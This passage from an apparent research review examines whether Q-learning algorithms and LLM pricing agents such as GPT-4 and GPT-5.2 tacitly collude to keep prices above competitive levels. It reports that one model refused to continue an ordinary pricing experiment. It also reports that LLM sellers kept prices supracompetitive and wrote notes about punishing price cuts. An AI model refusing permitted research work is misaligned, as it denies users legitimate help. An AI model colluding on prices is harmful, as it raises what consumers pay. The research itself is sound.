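*Artificial Collusion*, which is critical of the 2020 study, gives the clearest figures on how often Q-learners reach collusive equilibria. In the 2022 working-paper version, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel keep the logit market but allow only two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price. A strategy then specifies a price for each of four possible situations, so there are 16 strategies, few enough to check every pair.

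They found three kinds of equilibrium. In one, both sellers always charge the Nash price. Another is grim trigger. In the third, win-stay lose-shift, a seller charges the high price if both charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise. After one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for one period, then return to the high one. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learners in a different simplified market also learned this strategy.

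In 1,000 runs with a discount factor of 0.95, 41 percent of pairs settled on win-stay lose-shift and 2.4 percent on grim trigger. Another 3.6 percent always charged the Nash price, and about 53 percent settled on strategies that were not in equilibrium. Both sellers charged the monopoly price about 75 percent of the time. Even if the pairs in a collusive equilibrium always charged the monopoly price, they would account for less than 44 of those 75 percentage points, so the rest must come from pairs whose strategies were not in equilibrium.

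The same paper varied how fast exploration faded. At the standard rate, 46 percent of runs ended in a collusive equilibrium. That share fell to 16 percent when exploration faded ten times faster and to 1 percent when it faded a hundred times faster. Slower fading raised it only to 54 or 55 percent. More exploration therefore made genuine collusion more common in this game, up to a point, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that too little exploration explains all of it.

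The original 15-price experiment points to a similar split, since about half its sessions ended in mutual best replies. If two sellers both charge well above the Nash price and neither can gain by changing its strategy, undercutting must reduce the undercutter's later profits, or it would be the better strategy. Average profits were high, so few of the best-reply sessions can have been competitive. Roughly half of all sessions therefore probably involved genuine deterrence. The others may have come close to it, since sellers lost very little on average by not playing a best reply.

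### What a response to a price cut proves

Calvano and colleagues rely heavily on what happened after they forced one seller to cut its price. *Artificial Collusion* shows with a two-price example that the same pattern can appear when the sellers are not in a collusive equilibrium. Both sellers start at the high price, and the experimenter forces one of them to cut. Both charge the low price in the next period and return to the high price in the period after that. The seller forced to cut loses money overall if its discount factor is above 0.27.

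This looks like successful punishment, but the first seller's strategy in the example is to keep charging the high price after the second one cuts. The second seller could therefore undercut every period and earn 0.368 instead of 0.337 without ever facing a response. Testing only the first seller's cuts would miss this, so a researcher should force each seller to cut in turn and also try cuts that last longer than one period.

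*Artificial Collusion* also objects that average responses can hide very different individual ones. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the rival lowered its price in nearly every pair, which largely answers the objection as it applies to the direction of the response.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that a price increase by one seller set off an aggressive price war, just as a price cut did. Some pairs of algorithms settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and then punished each other for leaving them. This behaviour doesn't look much like a cartel's, since cartel members would have no obvious reason to punish a seller for charging more.

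In the 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues answer that punishing price rises is compatible with genuine collusion, since grim trigger also responds to any departure from the agreed price. Epivent and Lambin accept that the behaviour they found can occur in equilibrium. Both sides find this behaviour odd, and Calvano and colleagues call it puzzling that sellers learn it by trial and error. The finding weakens the comparison with human cartels, but a seller considering a price cut faces the same expected loss whether or not its rival would also have reacted to a price rise.

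*Less than meets the eye* (2024) goes further, arguing that high prices and apparent punishment both come from sellers experimenting simultaneously and adjusting slowly, and that neither causes the other. Its main evidence is that high prices can emerge quickly among memoryless or short-sighted learners. This shows that high prices do not require punishment, but it does not explain why prices fell to near cost in the 2023 experiments with random exploration when the sellers were made memoryless or short-sighted.

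A seller's own strategy can deter it from cutting its price. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) found algorithms that learned reward-punishment schemes that ignored the rival's actions, which Courthoud calls self-punishment. Researchers therefore have to check the rival's price after a forced cut, as well as whether the cut lost money.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) compared a running market with a copy in which they forced one seller to cut its price. In the logit pricing game, the rival Q-learner lowered its price by 1.30 for every 1.00 of the cut, and the cut lost money. A rival that always maximised its current profit would have lowered its price by only 0.29 to 0.44.

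This rules out a rival that was maximising current profit all along. It does not show whether the rival priced below the level that would maximise its current profit, as punishment in the strict sense requires. In the earlier example of a cut from 1.78 to 1.62, a rival maximising only current profit would also have lowered its price by 1.5 times the cut. But a rival that responds to a cut by dropping from a high price to that level can still deter undercutting.

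Tran and Yu also ran Q-learners in a simulated financial market, where traders with private information can earn more jointly by trading less. The learners went 86 percent of the way from the competitive outcome to the cartel outcome. But when Tran and Yu made one learner trade more aggressively, the other did not react, and the deviation was profitable. Short-sighted learners traded even less. The learners held back because random noise sometimes made aggressive trades look bad, and they then stopped trying them. Updating all the estimates with counterfactual profits removed this bias. The same kind of algorithm can therefore collude in one market and only appear to collude in another.

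### What other learning algorithms do

In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) compared Q-learning with three neural-network methods, DQN, PPO and SAC. DQN replaces the Q-learner's table with a network, PPO adjusts the probabilities of different prices directly, and SAC combines the two approaches. They tested the algorithms with identical products, with identical products and limited capacity, and with logit demand. Q-learners had two million periods to learn, and the other algorithms had 200,000.

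Q-learning colluded more than the neural-network methods, and PPO, one of those methods, colluded least overall. Collusion here means that both prices settled between the Nash and monopoly levels. Q-learning also more often left the two sellers at different prices, which Deng and colleagues attribute to poor exploration. All the neural-network methods colluded in every run when capacity was limited, but with logit demand they sometimes colluded and sometimes competed. When products were identical and capacity was unlimited, only one version of PPO ever reached competitive prices.

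Other studies of neural-network learners also disagree. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that PPO and DQN can charge supracompetitive prices without being told to. *Collusion of Reinforcement Learning-Based Pricing Algorithms in Episodic Markets* (Friedrich et al., 2024) found that such learners mostly competed, both in simple pricing games and in markets for goods with a sell-by date, though with some signs of collusion.

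In the round robin that Bichler and colleagues ran with identical products, 25 of the 28 pairings reached the competitive region. Q-learning was not among the seven algorithms tested. Some of them, such as the bandit algorithms UCB and Exp3, learn only from the profits of the prices they have charged. Three others use the rival's price to work out what every price would have earned.

When both sellers had this extra information, they reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods. When only one had it, the median time was 50,000 periods. When neither had it, the median was 600,000, and times ranged from roughly 100,000 to 10 million. Some of the high prices that Deng and colleagues observed with identical products after 200,000 periods might therefore have fallen in longer runs, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

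Theory explains the competitive result for some learners. Two of the seven algorithms guarantee no "swap regret", which means that a seller could not have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one price with another price. With identical products and a price grid, two such sellers can each earn no more than the margin of a single grid step. Exp3 has a weaker guarantee, which compares its earnings only with those of the best single price. That guarantee allows high prices, but Exp3 still reached the competitive region when it played against itself.

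Besides the two UCB sellers mentioned earlier, the exceptions were UCB against PPO, with a price index of 0.25, and PPO against an algorithm that predicts its rival's price from past prices, with 0.46. UCB does not use its rival's price, so it cannot follow a strategy of punishing price cuts. A more likely explanation is that two UCB sellers try the same prices at about the same time, as in the worked example. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai studied algorithms that experiment with prices while ignoring their competitors. Long-run prices reached the monopoly level when the experiments were informative, and the Nash level when noise obscured their results.

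Firms would also have a reason not to choose Q-learning. *Artificial Collusion* measured discounted profit from the first period, with a discount factor of 0.9999. When both firms used Q-learning, each had a profit index of 0.49. When one switched to Exp3, its index rose to 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner's fell to 0.26. When both switched, each had an index of 0.37, so the choice of algorithm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Abada and colleagues also found that a more sophisticated neural-network method consistently earned more than Q-learning when the two competed.

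The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the simulations have both firms start at the same moment with the same algorithm, settings and list of prices. It calls this much coordination unlikely without an explicit agreement. This objection questions whether firms would ever reach the simulated outcome, but it does not show that the Q-learners' collusion in the simulation was spurious.

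### What this means for predicting LLM prices

Q-learners can genuinely collude, but whether they do depends on details of the algorithm that LLM agents lack. In the 2023 experiments, changing the starting estimates and the exploration method lowered memoryless sellers' prices from high to nearly competitive. An LLM agent has no table of starting estimates, no learning rate and no schedule of random prices. Even among algorithms that learn by trial and error, PPO often prices competitively where Q-learning does not.

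An LLM agent might also avoid the mistake in the worked example, because it could work out that a price cut would be profitable without having tried one. It could make other mistakes, such as misjudging how customers respond to prices. The Q-learning results are therefore a reason to test LLM agents for collusion, but they do not predict what prices those agents will charge. They are more useful as a source of experiments that researchers can repeat with LLM agents, such as removing the sellers' memory, removing their patience, and forcing each seller in turn to cut its price.

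## Building and running a language-model seller

A researcher who uses a language model as a seller has to describe the market to it in words. In an experiment first released in January 2024 and revised in August 2026, Fish and colleagues wrote a program to do this. After each period, the program calculates sales and profits and puts them into the next prompt. The model, GPT-4 in the main experiment, stays the same throughout.

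### What the prompt contains

The prompt has five parts. The first, the prompt prefix, makes the user's long-run profit the top priority. It doesn't mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, or reveal that the rival is also a computer program.

The prompt next gives the cost of making one unit and a price ceiling. When the cost is $1, the ceiling is worded "No customer would pay more than $4.51." Fish and colleagues got this figure by multiplying the monopoly price by about 2.34, which they drew at random between 1.5 and 2.5. The sentence is not quite true, because under logit demand a few customers buy at any price, but fewer than one in 10,000 would buy at $4.51. The ceiling is meant to stop the model from trying absurd prices. It is too high to reveal the monopoly price of $1.925, though it may encourage high opening prices.

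The third part is a record of up to 100 past periods, showing the seller's own price, sales and profit and the rival's price. The seller never sees the demand formula or the rival's profit. The fourth part is two text files, one for plans and one for insights, that the model wrote in the previous period. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the seller has only these notes for information from more than 100 periods ago.

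The prompt ends with a template for the reply, in which the model must write its observations, then new plans and insights, and finally a price. Language models tend to do better on complex tasks when they write out their reasoning before answering. The new notes replace the old ones, so the model loses any lesson it doesn't copy over.

Fish and colleagues also multiplied sales by 100, because a model is more likely to make sense of 80.4 units than of 0.804. They ran a third of the markets at each of three currency scales (1, 3.2 and 10). At the largest scale, the cost is $10, the Nash price $14.73 and the monopoly price $19.25. A Q-learner would behave identically at all three, since scaling every profit scales every entry in its table by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. A language model might behave differently, because it was trained on a lot of text about goods that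 cost $1.50 and goods that cost $15.

### One period, from prompt to price

Fish and colleagues print a complete prompt from period 10 of one market, with slightly different opening instructions from those in the main experiment. It contains this record:

| Period | Own price | Rival's price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.75 | 88.07 | 44.04 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 21.19 | 21.19 |
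| 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 9.00 | 13.50 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 70.54 | 52.90 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 74.78 | 48.60 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 21.53 | 24.76 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 32.89 | 31.25 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 39.23 | 33.35 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 40.83 | 32.66 |

In its notes from period 9, the model wrote that pricing slightly below the competitor earns the most and that the ideal gap is about 0.25 to 0.50. It also wrote a plan to keep that gap for a few periods and gather data.

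After nine periods, the model's notes already recorded that undercutting raises profit, which a Q-learner can take many thousands of periods to learn. But the model's rule is only partly right. If the rival stays at 1.80, the logit formula gives a best price of about 1.61 and a profit of 36.4. Undercutting by 0.25 would earn 35.9, but undercutting by 0.50 would earn only 25.1, less than the seller earned by matching its rival in period 9. Large gaps were profitable in periods 4 and 5 because the rival was charging far more than the monopoly price. The notes also contain no forecast of how the rival would respond.

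The model fills in the template, and the program extracts the price. If the reply doesn't follow the template, the program repeats the request up to ten times before abandoning the run. With GPT-4 alone in the market, it had to repeat the request only 0.3 percent of the time. The rival's price comes from a separate call with its own prompt and notes, so the sellers can influence each other only through their prices. The model's replies are partly random, so the same prompt can produce different prices, and a single run is weak evidence of how the sellers usually price.

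### Pricing without a rival

If a model can't find the best price as the only seller, a high price in a market with two sellers may just be a mistake. Fish and colleagues therefore first tested five models as monopolists. With one product and the standard parameters, the most profitable price is about 1.80. This is lower than the two-product monopoly price of 1.925 because a firm with two products keeps some of the customers who leave either one. Each model had three 300-period runs, one at each currency scale. To pass, a model had to keep its prices within 5 percent of the best price for most of the last 100 periods.

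GPT-4 passed all three times. After period 100, it captured 99 percent of the maximum profit in 96 percent of periods. The other four models never passed:

- Claude Instant settled on a price in every run, but always the wrong one.
- GPT-3.5 settled in only one run, also on a wrong price.
- Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two runs, in one case because its advice might help to manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers. In the third it settled on a wrong price.
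- Llama 2 Chat 13B never managed to keep to the template.

The notes contributed to GPT-4's success: when the program erased them, GPT-4 found the monopoly price only half as often. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used the same check to choose a cheaper substitute for GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 failed the check, but its successor, DeepSeek-V3.1, priced well enough to use.

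This monopoly test is fairly easy to pass, because a monopolist's best price never changes and trial and error will eventually find it. With a rival in the market, a seller's best price changes whenever the rival's price does. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested models as single sellers in markets where demand drifted or moved in cycles. Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed the best price closely in ten of twelve simple markets, but GPT-5 adapted far less well, even though it passes the ordinary monopoly test every time.

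### Two GPT-4 sellers

In the main experiment, two GPT-4 sellers competed for 300 periods in each market. Fish and colleagues used two prompt prefixes that differed only in their closing lines. They ran 21 markets with each prefix, seven at each of three currency scales, for a total of 42 markets and about 25,000 model calls. They measured average prices and profits over the last 50 periods.

Prices ended up above the Nash price under both prefixes. With the prefix that led to lower prices, the average price was 1.689 and the average profit was 28.6 per period, compared with a Nash profit of 22.3 and a monopoly profit of 33.75. These averages correspond to a price index of 0.48 and a profit index of 0.55. With the other prefix, prices were substantially higher and profits came close to the monopoly level.

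The Q-learners reached a profit index of 0.85 in the same market, but only after hundreds of thousands of periods. The LLM sellers needed no training in this market, which removes one of the main practical objections to the Q-learning result. The LLM runs end at period 300 whether or not the sellers have settled, so the experiment shows that high prices can appear quickly, but not how long they would last.

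Fish and colleagues then repeated the experiment with noisy demand, following a check that Calvano and colleagues had made with Q-learners. In each period, they randomly set the value of buying nothing to −0.05, 0 or 0.05, and they warned the models in the prompt that the same price might earn different profits on different days. They ran another 21 markets with each prefix, and prices and profits again exceeded the Nash level under both prefixes.

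This noise is mild. At the monopoly price, it changes a firm's sales by only 5 or 6 percent, while the best one-period price cut raises its profit by 22 percent. The sellers can also still see each other's prices, so they can detect a price cut despite the noise. The check shows that the result doesn't depend on a perfectly repeatable market, but not that LLM sellers would keep prices high if they had to guess whether a rival had undercut them. Prices also stayed above the Nash level when one product was better than the other.

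Other researchers have had mixed results with the same design. Bichler and colleagues rebuilt the agent and again found prices close to the monopoly level in the logit market. Garra kept the prompts and the market but used DeepSeek-V3.1, with 21 runs per prefix. With one prefix, 76 percent of runs ended above the Nash price and about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the other, 29 percent of runs ended above the Nash price, and the average price was below it. Prices are therefore supracompetitive under both prefixes with GPT-4, but not with every model that can price competently alone.

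### A newer model

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a model released two years after the original runs. They set it to high reasoning effort, which lets it work through a problem at length before answering. They ran 21 markets, all with the prefix that had produced the higher prices in GPT-4. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19.

The two indices are

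$$\frac{1.79 - 1.473}{1.925 - 1.473} \approx 0.70 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{27.19 - 22.29}{33.75 - 22.29} \approx 0.43$$

for price and profit respectively. Fish and colleagues describe both averages as about halfway between the benchmarks, which is a fair description of the profit but understates the price.

The profit index is unexpectedly the lower of the two. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 in every period would each earn 32.5, for a profit index of 0.89. Prices in this experiment must therefore have varied between markets, between the two sellers in a market, or over time. Because profit peaks at the monopoly price, a mix of prices above and below it can have a high average while average profit stays low. For example, if half the markets were at the Nash price of 1.473 and half were at 2.10, above the monopoly price, the average price index would be 0.69 and the average profit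 index 0.40. These are very close to the observed values, even though half the markets would be fully competitive.

The medians suggest a less extreme pattern than the averages. Some very high prices probably pulled the average price up and the average profit down. The median price was 1.72 and the median profit 29.19, which correspond to indices of 0.55 and 0.60, so a typical GPT-5.2 market was a little more than halfway from competition to monopoly. This is clearly supracompetitive, but less profitable for the sellers than GPT-4's pricing with the same prefix.

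### Other model families

*EconEvals* extends the comparison to seven models from three companies. It keeps the logit market, the three currency scales and the 300 periods, with 21 runs for each model except GPT-4.1, which had 12. Its agent differs in that the model requests sales data and old notes as needed, and its instructions stress that it must explore all the options thoroughly. The score is the price index over the last 50 periods, with runs below 0 counted as 0 and runs above 1 counted as 1.

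| Model | Average price index | Standard deviation across runs | Monopoly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.28 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 0.24 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.39 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.27 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 3 of 3 |

Within each family, the newer models charged less. GPT-5 set prices close to the competitive level in nearly every run. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is hard to interpret because the model never found the monopoly price when it was the only seller.

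GPT-5.2's price index of 0.70 doesn't fit the idea that better models compete more. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 sellers differed in reasoning effort, agent design and instructions as well as in the model used. Any of these differences could explain the gap in their price indices, and no experiment has yet changed them one at a time.

A result for one agent is also a poor predictor of how another agent from the same company will price. In markets with four identical sellers, Lee found profit indices of 0.79 for a small Claude model, 0.72 for a small Gemini model and 0.24 for a DeepSeek model. The Claude model was the most collusive of Lee's models by this measure, but Claude 4 Sonnet had the second-lowest price index in *EconEvals*. The two results don't contradict each other, because Lee's sellers had shorter records and different instructions.

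### How the two kinds of seller differ

Prior knowledge might make LLM agents compete harder than Q-learners. Fish and colleagues asked fresh GPT-4 agents, with no market data, whether pricing below a competitor would typically sell more of the product. All 40 answers were yes, so a failure to realise that lower prices attract customers is unlikely to explain why the agents keep prices high.

Language-model sellers could fail to learn how much a price cut would earn, because they try only the prices that their model picks. GPT-4's notes often recommended staying in a price range that had earned well, and a seller that follows such advice may never test a lower one. Newer models may be less prone to this. In a purchasing task in *EconEvals*, the reasoning model o4-mini tried more distinct options than its predecessor o3-mini, and three later models tried more than o4-mini. If the same is true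 of pricing, newer models should find profitable price cuts more often, and their prices should fall unless rivals punish those cuts.

A Q-learner repeatedly revisits many of its 225 states, but an LLM agent's state is its record and notes, which almost never repeat exactly. The agent therefore has to generalise from what it has seen, as the model did when it derived a rule about price gaps from nine periods. It can also respond to a price cut from 50 periods ago, which a Q-learner with a one-period memory cannot do.

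The table lists these and the other main differences, with the prediction that follows from each.

| | Q-learner | LLM agent | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | None. The starting table assumes a rival that prices at random. | Whatever the model learned in training, including basic economics. | LLM prices depend on the choice of model from the first period. Q-learners all start from the same ignorance. |
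| Objective | Discounted profit, with an exact discount factor in every update. | A request in words for long-run profit. | Changes of wording can move LLM prices. A stated discount factor may have less effect than it has on a Q-learner. |
| State | Last period's two prices. | Up to 100 periods of prices, sales and profits, plus notes. | LLM agents can punish a price cut for longer or after a delay. Changing what they see should change their prices. |
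| Exploration | Random prices, on a schedule that fades to zero. | Prices that the model chooses to try, with some randomness in its replies. | LLM agents can skip pointless experiments, but they may settle on a high price without testing a cut. |
| Updating | A formula changes one table entry per period. | New data and rewritten notes change the prompt. The model stays fixed. | LLM agents adapt to a new rival faster, but they can lose a lesson or draw a wrong one from a few periods. |
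| Speed | About 850,000 periods to settle at typical settings. | High prices within 300 periods. | LLM agents could raise prices within a commercially relevant time. Longer runs may end differently. |
| Sensitivity to units | None. | Possible, because the model reads prices as text. | LLM results may vary with the currency scale, so a test at one scale may not carry over to another. |

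## Choosing what the seller remembers and sees

A seller can punish a price cut only if it finds out about the cut and still has that information when it next sets a price. Researchers can therefore test what keeps prices high by taking away a seller's memory or its view of the rival's prices.

Changing what a seller remembers is a cleaner test for Q-learners than for LLM agents, because the designer of a Q-learner sets its memory exactly by choosing which past prices define the rows of its table. An LLM agent remembers through its record of past periods and its notes.

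### How much a Q-learner needs to remember

The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study remember only the last period's prices, yet their price wars last almost six periods. They can do this because the last prices show how far a price war has gone. After a cut from 1.78, the two sellers might charge 1.54 and 1.56, then gradually raise their prices back up. Each pair of prices has its own row in the table, so a seller can learn a different reply at each stage. Calvano and colleagues argue that this variety of price pairs can substitute for a longer memory, and they cite proofs by Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian that players with short memories can sustain a wide range of outcomes. But if a seller doesn't react to a cut immediately and its rival returns to the old price, it retains no record of the cut.

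Without memory, a seller's table shrinks to 15 entries, one for each price. Calvano and colleagues found that memoryless sellers earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid alone would produce. They conclude that sellers with a memory must have learned more sophisticated strategies, since otherwise they would price as competitively as the memoryless sellers.

Removing memory also shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15, so each entry gets 225 times as many updates and memoryless sellers estimate much more accurately what undercutting earns. This weakens the test, because removing memory would have lowered prices even if poor learning had caused the high prices. The earlier result that profits collapse at a discount factor of 0.35 is more convincing on this point, because the table stayed the same size.

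A longer memory gives a Q-learning seller a larger table to learn. Keppo and colleagues point out that with *N* sellers, *P* prices and a memory of *H* periods, the table needs $P^{NH}$ rows. With two sellers and 15 prices, that is 225 rows for one period, 50,625 for two, and more than $10^{235}$ for the 100 periods that an LLM agent typically sees.

Calvano and colleagues tested longer memories but put the results in an online appendix. In the article itself, adding a third seller increased the table to about 50,000 entries, and the profit index fell from 0.85 to 0.64. When exploration faded more slowly, the index recovered to about 0.75, so part of the fall came from the sellers having too little experience with each entry. A longer memory would also enlarge the table and cause the same problem.

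### The price record and the notes

Extending an LLM agent's memory by one period takes one more line of text. But the researcher doesn't fully control what the agent remembers, because the model writes its own notes. An agent that is shown only the last five periods may still have a note about a price war 50 periods ago.

The content of a seller's notes can change prices. In markets with two GPT-4 sellers, Fish and colleagues went back to an early period, replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its insights. Prices were then substantially higher than without the change. This does not show what sellers would charge with no notes. Removing the notes could lower prices if a seller forgot that a price war had been costly, or raise them if it never discovered that a price cut was profitable.

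Bichler and colleagues varied the length of the price record given to two sellers running Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the logit market. In both versions, the sellers chose from 21 prices, saw each other's prices and kept notes. The average price index was 1.09 with a record of 100 periods and 1.13 with a record of five, so the much shorter record did not lower prices.

Theory would predict this, since a seller needs only the latest period to see that its rival has cut its price. But each figure is an average of only five runs, and the notes could have preserved anything important from earlier periods. A test of whether LLM agents can keep prices high without a memory would have to remove the notes as well.

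### Raw records and summaries

How the record is organised matters much more than its length. Bichler and colleagues compared two kinds of LLM seller in a market with identical products. Each unit costs 0.10 to make, and customers buy 1,000 units from the cheapest seller if its price is at most 0.36. Sellers choose from a grid of 21 prices, and the competitive region for two sellers is the lowest three, from 0.10 to 0.126. The price index in this market is 0 at cost and 1 at 0.36.

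The first kind of seller follows the design of Fish and colleagues. Each period, it reads a raw record of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices, and then posts one price. In five runs of 300 periods, two such sellers charged an average of 0.322, which gives a price index of 0.85.

The second kind of seller decides only every 25 or 50 periods. It assigns a probability to each of the 21 prices, and the program draws prices from this distribution until the next decision. It never sees the rival's price. Its record has one row for each price it has charged, with the number of periods, average sales, average profit and a few other statistics. In ten runs of 2,000 periods, two such sellers charged an average of 0.113, well inside the competitive region. This was true of both the 25-period and 50-period versions.

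A summary can make undercutting look better than it is. Suppose both sellers charge 0.36, so each sells 500 units and earns 130. One seller then cuts its price by a single step to 0.347, sells all 1,000 units and earns 247. The rival responds by starting a price war, and the first seller follows it down and earns much less for several periods. A raw record lists the cut, the response and the lower profits in order. The summary puts the profit of 247 in the row for 0.347 and the later profits in the rows for lower prices, so the seller cannot easily tell that the cut led to the lower profits.

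An average profit for each price is also roughly what a memoryless Q-learner stores. Bichler and colleagues found that a simple rule of this kind reproduces much of what the 25-period seller does. The rule gives the price at grid step *k* the score

$$S_k = v_k - 0.018\,\phi_k - 0.096\,\max(k-m,\,0)$$

Here $v_k$ is the recent profit at that price as a share of what a monopolist would earn, $\phi_k$ measures how often the price recently sold nothing, and *m* is the step the seller used most often in its last block of periods. The rule is more likely to choose prices with higher scores. It also tries slightly higher prices and keeps more than half of its weight on the seller's own recent prices. The last term discourages price increases. To score about as well as the price at *m*, a price three steps higher must have earned more recent profit, by 29 percent of monopoly profit.

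The rule contains no term for the rival's price. When Bichler and colleagues replaced the LLM seller with it in 70 simulated markets, the rule's final price differed from the LLM seller's by 0.020 on average. For the other mechanisms they tried, the average difference was 0.033 to 0.074. This suggests that the summary-based sellers mostly search for profitable prices, without working out how a rival would respond.

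### Which feature lowers the price

The comparison with identical products can't show which feature made the difference, because the two kinds of seller differ in what form their decisions take, how the record is laid out, how visible the rival's price is, how much time passes between decisions and how long the runs last. The 25-period version also had more neutral instructions. But the instructions alone can't explain the result, because the 50-period version had the same profit-maximising instructions as the first kind of seller and still priced competitively.

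Bichler and colleagues returned to the logit market and changed the first kind of seller step by step to separate the effects of some of the other features. Each figure below is the average of five runs.

| Decision | Record | Rival's price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price | Raw | Visible | 0.97 |
| Probabilities | Raw | Visible | 1.07 |
| One price | Raw | Hidden | 0.56 |
| One price | Summary | Visible | 0.53 |
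| One price | Summary | Hidden | 0.31 |
| Probabilities | Summary | Hidden | 0.24 |
| Probabilities, every 50 periods | Summary | Hidden | 0.14 |

Asking sellers for probabilities instead of a single price did not lower prices, and neither did having them decide less often. Sellers that saw raw records and rival prices still had an index of 1.04 when they issued probabilities every 50 periods. Either hiding the rival's price or summarising the record cut the index by almost half, and doing both cut it by about two thirds.

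The effect of the summary is more certain than the effect of hiding the rival's price. All five runs with a summary ended below all five runs of the original seller, which ranged from 0.92 to 1.01. With the rival's price hidden, the runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, so some pairs of sellers kept prices high without seeing each other's prices.

The two changes also overlap. Even when the rival's price is visible, the summary gives only its average for each of the seller's own prices, so summarising the record also hides what the rival charged in any particular period. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of losing the order of events from the effect of losing detail about the rival.

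It also doesn't settle what lowered prices when the products were identical. In the logit market, a seller that has been undercut loses some of its customers, and the size of the loss indicates how far the rival has cut. With identical products it loses all of them, however small the cut, so hiding the rival's price might have a different effect. The effect might also differ when the two sellers are not the same. In mixed markets, Bichler and colleagues found that a seller that could not see its rival's price sometimes followed it upwards.

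In the logit markets with high prices, the two sellers together could have gained between 14 and 18 units of profit in a single period by each choosing its best reply. With summaries and hidden prices, the possible gain was only 1 to 3 units. For comparison, each seller earns 33.75 at the monopoly price, and its best one-period price cut adds about 7.4. The high-price sellers were passing up a substantial immediate gain, either because they expected retaliation or because they had stopped looking for something better. The second explanation is plausible because the original sellers repeated their previous price in 92 percent of their last 50 decisions.

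How much a seller writes about its rival in its notes is an unreliable guide to how high its price will be. Bichler and colleagues searched the notes for phrases about the rival, such as mentions of price wars and undercutting. These appeared in 98 percent of the original sellers' notes, and in 3 to 6 percent when sellers chose from the grid, the record was summarised and the rival's price was hidden. When the record was summarised but the rival's price stayed visible, 82 percent of the notes still contained such phrases, even though prices had fallen by almost as much as a drop from 1.92 to 1.72.

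### When a price cut might go unnoticed

Keppo and colleagues model the visibility of prices as a probability $\rho$ that the rival detects a price cut. If the rival detects the cut, both sellers charge the Nash price forever. Otherwise, they carry on as before. There are no false alarms.

A seller that cuts its price from the monopoly level gains $\pi^D - \pi^M$ immediately. With probability $\rho$, it then loses $\pi^M - \pi^N$ in every later period. Holding the price is at least as good when

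$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D - \pi^M}{(\pi^D - \pi^M) + \rho\,(\pi^M - \pi^N)} = \frac{0.0742}{0.0742 + 0.1146\,\rho}$$

The numbers on the right are again for the two-firm logit market. A cheating seller can choose its most profitable price cut and does not have to drop to the Nash price.

| Chance that the rival detects a cut | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.72 |
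| 10% | 0.87 |
| 3.4% | 0.95 |
| 0% | No discount factor below 1 is enough |

A seller's incentive to undercut depends on how likely its rival is to detect the cut. If only one seller is poorly informed, the well-informed seller therefore has more reason to undercut.

Keppo and colleagues tested this with two sellers running a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both with a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts. When both could see past prices, they converged on an average price of 1.80, 22 percent above the Nash price. When one could see only its own prices, sales and profits, the average fell to 1.58, 7 percent above Nash, and the price index fell from 0.73 to 0.23. Each condition had ten runs, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

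The direction fits the model, and so does which seller undercut the other. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the poorly informed seller set a price of 1.60 early on and stayed there. The other seller tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55.

The size of the fall is harder to explain with the model, because at a discount factor of 0.95, even a 3.4 percent chance of detecting a price cut can sustain the monopoly price. The poorly informed seller could also have detected cuts from its own sales. If both sellers charge 1.925 and one cuts to 1.662, the other's share of customers drops from 36 to 22 percent. Demand in this market doesn't fluctuate, so if a seller's sales drop while its own price is constant, its rival must have cut its price.

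A simpler explanation is that the sellers never reached a price high enough to need a threat of punishment to sustain it. Against a rival that stays at 1.60, a seller maximises its current profit by charging about 1.53, which earns 0.278. The well-informed seller charged 1.55 and earned 0.277, so it behaved almost exactly as a short-sighted seller would. Its price remained above the Nash level because its rival stayed at 1.60.

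The result was also weaker when Keppo and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Hiding the rival's prices from one seller lowered the average price from 57 to 42 percent above the Nash price. Both averages are above the monopoly price, which is 31 percent above Nash. Two sellers that both charged the first average, 2.31, would earn 0.239 each, while at the second, 2.09, they would earn 0.318 each. The lower prices helped customers but probably also raised the sellers' profits, because they were closer to the monopoly price, so the change is hard to describe as a breakdown of collusion.

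### Where the comparison with Q-learners holds

As the Q-learning results would predict, LLM sellers price more competitively when they know only how much each of their own prices has earned. A Q-learner without past prices in its state cannot respond to a price cut at all, but an LLM agent can still use its notes and recent sales to do so. This may be why LLM sellers that had summaries but could not see rivals' prices stayed somewhat above the competitive level in the logit market.

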